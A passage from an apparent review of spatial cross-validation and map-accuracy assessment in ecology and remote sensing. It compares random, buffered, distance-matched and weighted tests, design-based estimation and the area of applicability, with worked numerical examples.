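Researchers disagree about how far apart to keep training and test data in a buffered test. Most start from the range of spatial autocorrelation, but the recommendations listed by Mahoney's group differ on whether to use the range of the response, the predictors or the residuals. In Ploton's data, the range is about 120 kilometres for the response and 250 to 500 kilometres for the predictors. The residuals of the random test have no spatial structure, so using them would call for no buffer. R² would range from 0.50 to zero depending on the rule.

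Ploton's group set the size of its clusters by the range of the response, rounded up to 150 kilometres. But the 44-cluster test gave almost the same R² as a 50-kilometre buffer, and the group concluded that its clusters were too small to keep every test pixel far enough from the training data.

Mahoney and colleagues compared the methods on 100 simulated landscapes of 2,500 cells each. They trained random forests on seven predictors, four of which had no influence on the response and were included only to allow overfitting. Spatial methods generally estimated the model's performance better than random folds did, and the best method combined a held-out group of neighbouring cells with a buffer around it. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, tested blocks of several sizes on species data.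 One block distance was among the best options, as were groups formed by similarity of environment instead of location. No rule has emerged for choosing the right block size in advance for a new data set.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single distance by reporting the whole curve of accuracy against distance, as Ploton's group did. The group also used its curve to map the R² expected at each forest pixel, given its distance from the nearest training pixel.

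### The same pattern in global maps

Ploton's group also re-examined the global map of soil nematodes. The map's reported R² was 0.86, from random ten-fold cross-validation with 73 predictors. A random forest trained on the same data with only latitude and longitude as predictors reached 0.80. Climate and soil may still matter to nematodes, but a random test can't show that they do if coordinates alone predict nearly as well.

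Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) worked with data from published global maps and scored models with both random and spatial cross-validation. An earlier conference abstract, *Global maps from local data* (Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues, 2022), describes a comparison with three original studies, which covered nematodes, potential tree cover and specific leaf area, the area of a leaf divided by its dry mass. Linnenbrink and colleagues report the scores for two of them:

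| Global map | R², random test | R², spatial test |
|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Specific leaf area | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Both scores fall by more than half. The random score for nematodes is far below the 0.86 of the original map, so scores from different set-ups are not comparable, even for the same organism and the same kind of test. Ludwig and colleagues found that dropping predictors that did not help in spatial prediction improved transfer without reducing accuracy in densely sampled areas, as one would expect if those predictors had mainly revealed location. They still concluded that the available field data did not allow reliable global predictions without gaps.

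A model can keep some of its skill in a spatial test even when its error rises sharply. *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon* (2025) reports an error of 4.8 trees per square kilometre in ordinary cross-validation and 10.5 in spatial cross-validation, but the average R² in the spatial test was still 0.6.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

A year after Ploton's study, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial cross-validation, the method Ploton used, has "no theoretical underpinning" and makes maps look much worse than they are.

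They tested the claim where they could know the right answer. As the truth, they took an existing biomass map for a rectangle of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 kilometres. They drew 500 one-kilometre cells from it, trained a random forest with 28 predictors on those cells, and predicted all the others. Comparing the predictions with the full map gave the true RMSE. Then they estimated that RMSE from the 500 training cells with random folds, with spatial clusters and with a buffer of 350 kilometres, using the same procedures as Ploton's group. They repeated all this 500 times for each of three ways of drawing the training cells:

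| Training cells | Random folds | Spatial clusters | 350 km buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid with a random start | nearly unbiased | error too high | error far too high |
| Random | nearly unbiased | error too high | error far too high |
| Clustered | error too low | error too high | error far too high |

The distances explain the first two rows. With 500 cells scattered at random over this area, the average place is about 28 kilometres from the nearest one. With ten random folds, each model has 450 training cells, and the average test cell is about 29 kilometres from the nearest, so the test closely matches how the model will be used. In the buffered test, every training cell is at least 350 kilometres from the test cell. A circle of that radius covers a quarter of the area, so for a test cell in the middle, the buffer removes about 125 of the 500 training cells, including those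 with the most similar climates and soils.

Wadoux's group sees a contradiction in spatial cross-validation. Test points must be far from the training data to be independent of it, but that distance also forces the model to extrapolate in predictor space. Roberts and colleagues warned of this effect in 2017. If temperature falls from south to north, holding out the northernmost block removes all the cold sites from training. The test then measures how well the model extrapolates to cold places, even if making the finished map requires no extrapolation.

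The "true" biomass map in the simulation was a model's output, partly derived from the same kind of satellite data used as predictors. Biomass is probably easier to predict in the simulation than in a real forest, so errors in a real forest may differ in size. The comparison between tests requires only a known map with a realistic spatial pattern, which the simulation provided.

### Estimating accuracy from a probability sample

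Wadoux and colleagues recommend a much older method, *design-based estimation*. The surveyor divides the target region into N cells. The map's true mean squared error is the average of (predicted − actual)² over all N cells, and calculating it would require measuring the response in every one. Instead, the surveyor draws n cells at random, measures the response there, and averages their squared errors. If every cell had the same chance of selection, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples that could have been drawn equals the true value. The square root of the estimate then estimates the RMSE. If the chances differed, each squared error is weighted in inverse proportion to its cell's chance. The method requires that every cell has some chance of selection and that the surveyor knows the chances of the cells drawn. A sample that meets both requirements is a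 *probability sample*.

Suppose a map has 9,000 lowland cells and 1,000 mountain cells, and surveyors randomly sample 90 lowland cells (1 percent) and 50 mountain cells (5 percent). If the average squared error is 400 in the lowland sample and 2,500 in the mountain sample, the estimate for the whole map is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 2,500 = 610, an RMSE of about 25. An unweighted average over the 140 sampled cells would give 1,150, an RMSE of about 34, because the surveyors oversampled the mountains.

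This argument doesn't depend on the mapping model or on how similar neighbouring cells are, because the randomness comes from drawing the cells. Some of the drawn cells will lie right beside a training plot, but they don't bias the estimate, because such cells are about as common in the sample as on the map. In the Amazon simulation, a separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates that varied little between repetitions.

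The practical difficulty is collecting a global probability sample in the field. Cartographers have used probability samples to check global land cover maps, because a person can often read the right label from a detailed satellite image. Counting nematodes requires someone to dig at each chosen spot, even if it is in a war zone or several days' walk from a road. Meyer and Pebesma accept design-based estimation wherever a probability sample exists, but find it hard to imagine anyone ever collecting one through fieldwork across the whole planet.

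### Accuracy of a map or reach of a model

The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Both find that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered data, as it was in Wadoux's own simulation. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that some later studies have nevertheless cited Wadoux's paper to justify random folds. If those studies use clustered data, the simulation is evidence against that choice. The four critics addressed clustered data a year later in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). Later simulations also confirmed that spatial cross-validation is usually too pessimistic about map accuracy, except when the samples are strongly clustered.

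The remaining disagreement is about what a test should estimate. Wadoux's group thinks it should estimate map accuracy, a fixed property of one map over one region. They doubt that "validating a model", as opposed to its map, has a clear meaning, and they object that Ploton's group claimed to validate a model while reporting a statistic for a map. Mahoney's group defends the distinction. Modellers also need to know how well a model performs on data unlike its training set, for instance when they tune it or apply it where no test data exist. Rolf argues that spatial cross-validation can be essential for judging this performance and still be the wrong tool for estimating map accuracy.

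In the example of the road with two villages, each camp is right about a different question. A map user on that road is on average 48.5 kilometres from a plot. Leaving out a whole group tests the model at four times that distance and generally makes the map look worse than it is. But if someone wants to use the model on another road 200 kilometres away, the whole-group test is the relevant one, and a probability sample from the first road would not help, however well the surveyors drew it.

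Ploton's central African result holds up fairly well against the objection about extrapolation. In the buffered test, the group kept a test pixel only if its conditions still fell within the range of the training data after the largest buffer had removed its neighbours. This excluded values outside the training range, though perhaps not new combinations of familiar values. The R² of nearly zero beyond 100 kilometres is therefore good evidence that the model cannot predict that far from its training data. It does not measure the accuracy of the whole map, because part of the forest lies close to the plots.

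Design-based estimation is impossible without measurements from the target region. Until someone collects them, only tests that hold out distant places resemble the task, and these tests need samples that are far enough apart. Meyer and Pebesma point out that a single cluster of samples contains no such distances. A few clusters contain some long distances but give little independent information about how conditions vary over them. Newer methods choose or weight the test points so that their distances from the training data match those of the target region. This resolves much of the disagreement over block size, but these methods can't test distances that are missing from the data.

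## How can accuracy be estimated for places without test data?

On the road with two villages, the test was much too easy for the map when single plots were held out and much too hard when a whole village was. A mapmaker can get closer to the right difficulty by changing which plots the model trains on in each test, or by giving some test results more weight.

### Deleting neighbours until the distances match

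In *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation* (2022), Milà, Mateu and colleagues proposed choosing the training data for each test so that the test distances have the same distribution as the prediction distances on the map. Matching only the average would not be enough. If about a quarter of the tests on the road held out a whole village and the rest held out a single plot, the average test distance would be 48.5 kilometres, the same as for the map, but no test would be anywhere near that distance.

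The method holds out one point at a time. For every distance r, it compares the share of test points that have a training point within r with the share of the map that does. Suppose 80 percent of the plots have another plot within 5 kilometres, but only 30 percent of the map has one that close, which makes the test too easy. The algorithm takes a plot with a close neighbour and deletes that neighbour from the training data for that plot's test only, so the nearest remaining plot may be 9 kilometres away. It repeats this until only 30 percent of the plots have a training plot within 5 kilometres, and does the same for longer distances. If the plots are spread randomly or evenly, the algorithm deletes almost nothing, and the method becomes ordinary leave-one-out testing.

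Milà (2026), in *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, works through the Spanish weather and air pollution stations described earlier, using random forests with four predictors for each response:

| | Stations | Average number of training stations per test | R² with one station held out | R² with matched distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual temperature | 195 | 193.9 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
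| Fine particles | 124 | 118.7 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

An ordinary leave-one-out test for fine particles trains on 123 stations. The matching removed only about four of them per test, and never more than 18, but R² fell by almost half. Losing four stations in 123 should hardly weaken a model, so most of the drop must come from losing the stations nearest the test station. The example has no independent sample to check whether the R² of 0.19 is correct.

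Deletion can also stop too early. According to its documentation, *spatial_nndm_cv*, an R function for the method, stops deleting data once a set minimum share remains, even if the test distances are still too short.

### The same idea with folds

Leave-one-out testing is too slow for large data sets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, therefore look for a small number of folds whose test distances match the map's. To compare candidates they use the *Wasserstein statistic*, W, which is the area between the two cumulative curves:

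W = ∫ |share of test points within r − share of the map within r| dr

W is measured in units of distance. With equal numbers of test points and map points, it is the average absolute difference between the two lists of distances after each is sorted. If four test points are 1, 1, 2 and 4 kilometres from the training data, and four places on the map are 2, 6, 10 and 14 kilometres away, the differences are 1, 5, 8 and 10, and W is 6 kilometres. If other folds put the test points at 2, 5, 11 and 14 kilometres, W falls to 0.5 kilometres. On the road with two villages, W is about 48 kilometres for the test with single plots and 150 for the test with whole villages.

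The search for folds has four steps.

1. A statistical test checks whether the training points are closer to each other than the map's places are to them. If they are not, the method returns ordinary random folds and stops.
2. If they are, a clustering algorithm groups the training points by their coordinates. It does this for up to 100 different numbers of groups, from the number of folds up to the number of points.
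3. For each grouping, the method puts the groups in order along the direction in which the points spread most, and deals them out to the folds in turn, so that neighbouring groups land in different folds. A few large groups give long test distances. Many tiny groups give nearly random folds with short ones.
4. The method calculates W for every candidate and keeps the folds with the smallest value.

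The group tested matched folds on a simulated response for the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points in five patterns from regular to strongly clustered. Matched folds gave reliable error estimates for all five patterns, although the estimates varied more between runs when the points were strongly clustered. Random folds and spatial clusters failed in largely the same ways as in Wadoux's simulation. For 4,000 clustered points, matching by folds took 1.2 minutes, while the leave-one-out version took 4.8 days.

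W also indicates how far to trust the result. Across the candidate folds in the Iberian simulation, W explained 66 percent of the variation in the error of the estimated RMSE. In a second simulation, with 5,000 training points for biomass across Europe, it explained only 28 percent, and matched folds gave RMSE estimates that were too low for the most clustered design. Linnenbrink and colleagues suspect that distances in predictor space, which the method ignores, matter more over a whole continent. The method also ignores the direction and location of the nearest point.

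A lower W does not always give a better error estimate. For strongly clustered points, two folds gave the lowest W, but each model then trained on only about half of the data and the error estimates were too high. Four or six folds gave better estimates despite a higher W.

Matching also needs data at the right distances. On the road with two villages, deleting data or choosing different folds cannot produce a test at 50 kilometres.

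The choice of cross-validation folds affects the map only if the mapmaker uses the resulting score to choose the predictors or the algorithm's settings. Otherwise, it affects only the score. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* notes that the final model generally trains on all the data.

### W as a measure of extrapolation

Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026) use the same statistic, W, to place a map on their scale from interpolation to extrapolation. Here W compares the distances among the training points with the prediction distances, before any folds are made. W is small when the training points are spread randomly over the target region and largest when they all lie outside the region.

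They calculated it for the four designs described earlier, which extend Wadoux's Amazon simulation and range from randomly spread training points to training points that all lie outside the target region. In each of 100 repetitions per design, they trained a random forest, estimated its RMSE with random folds, spatial blocks and matched folds, and compared the estimates with the true RMSE.

Matched folds were reliable for the first three designs, while random folds suited only the first. Spatial blocks put the test points much farther from the training data than the places being mapped. In the fourth design, every cross-validation scheme, including matched folds, overestimated accuracy.

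Short test distances cannot fully explain this last result, because blocks and matched folds came much closer to the required distances than random folds did. The target region also had predictor values that the training points lacked. A held-out training point can be far from all the others and still have a similar climate. The estimates agreed better with the truth when the researchers counted only places similar enough to the training data, an area the next section defines.

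### From one score to an error profile

A matched score is valid for only one map, because changing the target region changes the prediction distances. *Novel approaches to model assessment and interpretation in geospatial machine learning* (Brenning, 2022) introduced a more reusable summary, the *spatial prediction error profile*, which plots a model's error against prediction distance and works for any kind of model. Ploton's group drew a curve of this kind for central African biomass. A companion curve shows how much the model depends on each predictor at each distance. The explainer *Spatial machine-learning model diagnostics* recommends using it with the error profile to examine models that are otherwise hard to interpret.

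Given such a profile, one can estimate the error for any target region whose prediction distances fall within it. Suppose a model's average squared error is 1 near the training data, 4 at a middle distance and 9 far away:

| Distance | Squared error | Share of the tests | Share of the target region | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 70% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Middle | 4 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Far | 9 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

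The plain average over the tests is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.4. Weighted by the target region's shares, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.9. The RMSE rises from about 1.5 to 2.4, although the model and its errors at each distance are the same. This applies the earlier importance-weighting identity to distance classes instead of types of land. Brenning and Suesse call the procedure *distance-weighted cross-validation*.

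The price is precision. If there were 100 tests, the 10 far ones now carry half of the total weight, so one unusual error among them can move the whole estimate. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of tests when all weights are equal. In the example it is 100² / 301, or about 33, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as a plain average of 33 tests.

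### Weighting by distance and conditions together

Test cases can differ from the map in predictor values as well as distance. Air pollution monitors, for example, are mostly in cities, so tests at the right distance may still be in unrepresentative places. In *target-weighted cross-validation*, Brenning and Suesse weight the tests so that they resemble the target region in both predictor values and prediction distance.

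The method first needs tests that cover the necessary range of conditions and distances. These come from *buffered leave-one-out*, the buffered test described earlier, with a radius that varies at random from test to test, so the same station can be a near test once and a far test another time. The advice is to keep at least about 80 percent of the training data, so that the model in the test isn't much weaker than the real one.

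The weights come from *calibration weighting*, or raking, which survey statisticians use to make a sample match known population totals. Suppose 50 of 100 tests are urban and 50 rural, and 70 are near and 30 far. The target region is 10 percent urban and 90 percent rural, 30 percent near and 70 percent far. Raking first scales the urban and rural tests to the right totals, which spoils the distances. It then corrects the distances, which slightly spoils the land types, and repeats both corrections until the numbers settle:

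| Tests | Number | After matching land type | After matching distance | Final share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, near | 40 | 8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Urban, far | 10 | 2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Rural, near | 30 | 54 | 26.1 | 24.9 |
| Rural, far | 20 | 36 | 66.3 | 65.1 |

The final column has the right totals for both land type and distance, but not necessarily the right combinations. With these totals, places that are both rural and far could make up 60 to 70 percent of the target region. Raking gives 65.1 percent because it preserves the association between land type and distance found in the tests.

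The alternative, *importance-weighted cross-validation*, tries to match the combinations by directly estimating the ratio of target tasks to test tasks, usually with a classifier trained to tell them apart. With many predictors, this ratio is hard to estimate and can be unstable, so Brenning and Suesse prefer to match a few totals.

The comparison used simulated maps with 200 measurements each, placed at random, in ten clusters, or preferentially towards one end of an environmental gradient. The noise in the response also rose along this gradient. In 100 repetitions per setting, only target weighting and importance weighting with buffered tests stayed nearly unbiased for all three designs, both for random forests and for a form of regression kriging. Matched folds and distance weights removed the bias for clustered measurements, where distance was the main problem, but not for preferential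 ones. Holding out spatial clusters tended to overestimate the error. A second simulation, with 18 real environmental predictors and an invented species, produced a similar ranking.

The simulation was designed with exactly the two mismatches that the method corrects, so the method's success there is less surprising than the other methods' failures. More detailed weighting schemes, which included irrelevant predictors, gave no better average estimates and sharply reduced the effective sample size. For clustered measurements, the effective sample size fell from 58 percent of the tests under the simple scheme to 13 percent under the most detailed one.

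### Nitrogen dioxide in Germany

The method's main example with real data is annual mean nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes largely from traffic and other combustion, at 503 monitoring stations in Germany in 2018. Brenning and Suesse predicted it on a 2-kilometre grid from population density, elevation, distance to the coast and two measures of terrain. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2 percent of the country, and points on the grid are generally much farther from the nearest station than the stations are from each other.

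The weighted estimates of the RMSE were 15 to 35 percent lower than those of the other methods, even though the longer distances would be expected to make ordinary tests too optimistic. The unweighted tests contain far too many cities, where pollution varies more. The residuals of a linear model had three times as much variance in cities as in rural areas. The excess of cities affected the estimates more than distance did.

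A rough calculation gives a reduction of the right size. If the densest 2 percent of the country counts as cities, the squared error is 1 in rural areas and 3 in cities, and half of the stations are urban, then an unweighted test gives an average squared error of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The average for the whole country is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04. After taking square roots, the error for the whole country is 28 percent lower than the unweighted test's estimate.

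If the weighted estimate is right, random and spatial tests both overestimated the map's error, contrary to the common rule of thumb that random tests underestimate error and spatial tests are the stricter check. No independent sample of German air exists to confirm the estimate, and the effective sample size was only 63. The 10,000 buffered tests reuse the same 503 measurements, and a small number of stations outside the cities dominate the result. A national average is also a poor guide to accuracy in the cities, where most people live and errors are larger. Health researchers would want weights based on population instead of land area.

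### Crop maps with a known answer

Weighting has also been tested on real data with known answers. In *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel for subsidies. From these complete records they drew 1,000 parcels at a time the way field teams do, for example by favouring large parcels, low ground or a single pilot region. They trained a classifier to separate the most common crop from all others, estimated its accuracy with several methods, and compared the estimates with its accuracy on a random sample of 5,000 other parcels.

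The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines how many of the classifier's labels for a crop are right with how many of that crop's parcels it finds, and counts both classes equally. The table gives the average overestimate for the most damaging collection rule in each region:

| Region | Random folds | 5 km blocks | Distance-matched folds | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
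| Goriška, Slovenia | 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.058 |
| Vaucluse, France | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| Hérault, France | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône, France | 0.111 | 0.031 | −0.035 | −0.032 |
| Osnabrück, Germany | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.004 |

Blocks and matched folds barely reduced the three largest errors. In Goriška and Hérault, the damaging sampling rule favoured large parcels, so even test parcels far from the training data tended to be large and did not resemble the small ones that the team skipped.

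To compute the weights, Zaytar and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell labelled parcels from the rest of the region by their satellite embeddings. They converted its probabilities into weights with the formula that Fries and colleagues used for their flux towers. Their preferred method, *prediction-powered inference*, also uses the crop classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how often it is right across the whole region, then corrects this estimate with the weighted errors at the labelled parcels. Averaged over all regions and rules, weighting alone and prediction-powered inference both reduced the systematic error from 0.053 to 0.016, so most of the reduction came from the weights.

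In any single survey the gain is smaller. The typical error of one estimate fell from 0.057 to 0.040 with prediction-powered inference. In Osnabrück it rose from 0.027 to 0.037, because there was little bias to remove and weighting adds noise regardless. Weighting by the true sampling probabilities, which are known only in a simulation, left less bias on average than the embedding weights but gave slightly worse single estimates. Under the worst sampling rules, the effective sample size with the true probabilities fell as low as 12 out of 1,000.

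The researchers also deliberately chose regions where they expected large errors, and every parcel in the simulations had at least a small chance of selection. Real campaigns are less favourable. In Kenya, Zaytar's group re-examined the task of separating cropland from everything else, using labels from helmet cameras worn by people travelling along roads. The macro-F1 was 0.93 with random folds, 0.76 with blocks and 0.61 with prediction-powered inference, which had a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 0.82. The 2,478 labels had an effective sample size of 20. Every non-crop label was a point on the road itself, although 44 percent of the region has tree cover. The estimate is good evidence that 0.93 is too high, but it gives little indication of the correct figure.

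### What should more data achieve?

The methods so far aim at the right mix of test cases. Burt and colleagues start from a minimum requirement for any method, called *spatial consistency*. As validation data become denser everywhere in a region, the estimated error should approach the true error at the places to predict, whatever those places are. "Denser everywhere" means that the fill distance shrinks to zero, so every place ends up close to a validation point.

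A plain *holdout* averages the errors over all validation points, so it gives the same accuracy estimate for every target region. Suppose the model's squared error is 1 in the lowlands and 9 in the mountains, and 90 percent of the validation points are in the lowlands. The holdout estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, but the true error for the mountains alone is 9. Adding more validation points in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at 1.8.

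An obvious fix is to assign each target place the error at its nearest validation point and average these errors. This often works for a map with thousands of pixels. But if the target is a single place, such as an airport, the estimate depends on one noisy measurement, and denser data provide a closer point without reducing the noise. Burt and colleagues prove that using more neighbours doesn't always help if their number, k, depends only on the number of validation points, because any such rule fails for some arrangement of points.

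Their own estimator therefore chooses k by looking at where the points are. It rests on an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability:

error of the estimate ≤ L × ρ + β / √n_eff

Here ρ is the largest distance from a target place to its kth nearest validation point, and L is the most that the model's expected error can change per unit of distance. The constant β grows with the largest possible error and with the confidence one wants. The first term measures the danger of borrowing errors from places too far away, and the second the danger of relying on too few points. (The original writes the second term with the squared weights, which comes to the same thing.)

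Take a single target place, errors that can't exceed 1, a confidence of 90 percent, and an L of 0.01 per kilometre. Let the kth nearest validation point be 5√k kilometres away, as it roughly would be if the points were evenly scattered:

| k | Distance to the kth point (km) | First term | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
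| 128 | 57 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Among these, 32 neighbours give the lowest bound. For a map, the weight is already spread over many validation points, so the number of neighbours can be small. In a simulated task with 2,500 target places, the method never chose more than four.

L is usually unknown, so Burt and colleagues replace it with 1 when they choose k, and prove that the estimator remains consistent. With limited data, though, the chosen k depends on the unit of distance, so switching from kilometres to degrees may change it. The chosen k also no longer minimises the actual bound.

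The experiments support the theory fairly well. In one, a model trained on flat prices in England and Wales outside London predicted prices in London. The holdout greatly underestimated the model's error, while both nearest-neighbour versions estimated it well. For daily wind speed at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the holdout and the single neighbour both gave poor estimates and the adaptive method gave a good one. For January temperatures in the five largest American cities, with partly simulated data, the holdout was slightly better than the adaptive method, apparently because the weather stations were representative enough that averaging over all of them did little harm.

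The London result depended on validation data containing 21,179 sales inside the city, although the model was trained without any data from London. Burt and colleagues make no claim about places far from all observations, which their definition deliberately excludes.

### Where no test reaches

Every method in this section rearranges or reweights errors already measured. In the crop example, any test inside region A gives an error of zero, whether it uses random folds, a wide buffer or any set of weights, but the predictions for region B are 3 too low everywhere.

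Diagnostics can even look better when the tests miss some of the target region's conditions. Suppose the distance example with squared errors of 1, 4 and 9 had no far tests. Scaling the target shares for near and middle distances up to 100 percent gives an estimate of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, less than half the correct 5.9. Yet the effective sample size rises from 33 to 49, because no small group of tests now carries an extreme weight. A low effective sample size is a good warning, but a high one means little until someone has checked that the tests include all the conditions of the target region. Zaytar's group makes a similar point about random folds, which had the highest possible effective sample size and the largest average error.

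Mapmakers can check the distances by plotting the two cumulative curves, and the 2024 matching paper recommends always doing so. If the curve for the map continues beyond the longest test distance, the score does not apply to places farther away than that. The paper suggests using fewer folds or, if that fails, mapping a smaller area.

A leave-one-region-out test covers more than the others because each held-out region can differ from the rest in soils, farming or history as well as being distant from them. It supports a forecast for a new region if that region differs from the training regions about as much as they differ from each other. No calculation can establish that it does, and the number of regions also limits what the test can show. With four power stations, the test gives four errors, and the error at a fifth station could easily be larger than any of them.

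Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend distance matching for developing a model, and for estimating accuracy when no probability sample of the target region exists. They emphasise that it is not a substitute for such a sample.

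## How can one tell in advance where a model will fail?

A cross-validation score applies to places that resemble the test cases. Predictors are available for every pixel, so a mapmaker can check whether a place resembles them before anyone has measured the response there.

The spread among a random forest's trees does not reliably show where the model will fail. Each tree's prediction stays constant beyond the training range, so the spread is no larger there than at the edge of the range. When Meyer and Pebesma mapped the spread in a simulated example, it did not match the true errors. In 2020 they proposed instead measuring how far each pixel lies from the training data in predictor space, and they revised the method in 2021.

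### From predictors to an index

The calculation has four steps.

1. Scale each predictor by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If the training sites average 24 °C with a standard deviation of 2, a site at 28 °C gets the value 2.
2. Multiply each scaled predictor by its importance in the trained model. For a random forest, a common measure of importance is how much the squared error rises when one shuffles that predictor's values among the sites. Shuffling an irrelevant predictor changes almost nothing, so its weight is close to zero.
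3. For each new place, find the nearest training point in this weighted space, using ordinary straight-line distance.
4. Divide that distance by the average distance between all pairs of training points.

The result is the *dissimilarity index*:

DI = distance to the nearest training point / mean distance between training points

An index of 0 means that some training point has identical predictor values. An index above 1 means that the place is farther from its nearest training point, in predictor values, than the training points are from each other on average.

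Suppose a model has two predictors and three training sites, which lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) after scaling and weighting. The distances between the sites are 1, 1 and 1.41, which average 1.14. A new place at (3, 0) is 2 units from its nearest training site, so its index is 2 / 1.14 = 1.76. A place at (1.5, 0) is 0.5 units from its nearest training site, so its index is 0.5 / 1.14 = 0.44.

### Where to draw the line

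Meyer and Pebesma set a threshold for the index based on distances between training points in different cross-validation folds. They calculate the index of every training point as if it were new, measuring only to training points outside its own fold. They then remove outliers by the usual boxplot rule, which excludes values above the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The largest remaining value is the threshold, and the *area of applicability* consists of all places whose index does not exceed it.

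If each of the three training sites is its own fold, each is 1 unit from the nearest other site and has an index of 1 / 1.14 = 0.88, so the threshold is also 0.88. The place at (3, 0) lies outside the area of applicability and the place at (1.5, 0) lies inside.

The 2020 version instead set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training points' values. Meyer and Pebesma had compared six cut-offs, from the 25th percentile to the maximum, and found that this one made the cross-validation error match the true error inside the area almost exactly. In one of their examples, the older rule gives a threshold of 0.59 and the newer one 0.64. The newer rule is the default in the CAST software, according to its manual, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026). A separate R package, *waywiser* (2023), uses nearly the same rule, with the outlier cut-off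 itself as the threshold.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. They built 81 different responses from six climate variables, drew between 25 and 100 random training points, and trained a random forest on all 19 climate variables in the data set. Because they knew the true response at each of about 82,000 pixels, they could compare the cross-validation error with the true error inside and outside the area. The two agreed on average inside it, but the true error was considerably larger outside. In an example with 50 training points and a response between 0 and 1, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.08, while the true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The index was highest in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway.

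The agreement holds only for the average over the whole area. To estimate the error at a single pixel, Meyer and Pebesma order the cross-validated points by their index, calculate the RMSE in a window that slides along this order, and fit a curve that can only rise. Looking up each pixel's index on this curve gives a map of expected error. Across the 972 simulations, this estimate had an average R² of only 0.21 against the true error. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because even knowing the typical error at every pixel would not reveal which predictions happen to be close.

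Mapmakers have used the area of applicability mainly as a mask. *Soil carbon in the world's tidal marshes* describes a global map that leaves out every marsh outside this area. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) uses it to find out how much of the Carpathian mountains a model trained in a smaller region can cover.

### Counting similar training points

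The index depends on a single training point, the nearest one. A place next to one odd site gets the same value as a place surrounded by dozens of sites at that distance. To separate these cases, Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities to support the assessment*, count how many training points lie within the threshold distance of a new place. They call this count the *local point density*. In the example with three training sites, the threshold of 0.88 corresponds to a distance of 1:

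| New place | Dissimilarity index | Local point density |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 0.44 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.44 | 2 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.50 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 1.76 | 0 |

The first two places have the same index, but only one training site resembles the first, while two resemble the second. The third place has a slightly worse index, but all three training sites resemble it. A density of 0 means the place lies outside the area of applicability.

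Schumacher's group simulated one response for Europe and trained a random forest on 100 points, first placed at random and then grouped in ten clusters of ten. They cross-validated with distance-matched folds.

| | Random points | Clustered points |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation RMSE | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE, inside the area of applicability | 0.044 | 0.078 |
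| Share of the map inside the area | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| R² of error predicted from the index | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| R² of error predicted from density | 0.74 | 0.71 |

With random points, the cross-validation error was only half the true error for the whole map. A hundred random points can miss rare environments, and cross-validation can't measure the model's error there, however the folds are chosen. The figures imply an RMSE of roughly 0.3 in the tenth of the map outside the area of applicability, which would account for more than four fifths of the total squared error. Masking that tenth removed most of the gap between the cross-validation error and the true error.

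The last two rows compare how well the index and the density predict error inside the area. Density did better in both designs, and the gap was larger for clustered points. These R² values are for averages over groups of pixels with a similar index or density, which are much easier to predict than errors at single pixels. They also come from only two sets of training points. For the clustered design, the error estimates from density were far too high in parts of the map.

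Densities of similar training points can't be compared between data sets. The average pixel had 18 similar training points in the random design and 31 in the clustered one, but the clustered design had larger errors inside its area of applicability. One likely reason is that clustered folds produce a looser threshold, so more points count as similar. Another is that ten plots in the same valley count as ten points, although they supply little more information than one or two.

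The two measures can disagree on real data. Schumacher's group also mapped plant species richness in South America from 703 vegetation plots. Much of the western Amazon had a low index and a low density, meaning that each pixel there resembled at least one plot, but only a few. No independent data exist to show whether the predictions there were worse, but the map gives botanists a reason to sample the area next.

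### Ranges, hulls and unfamiliar images

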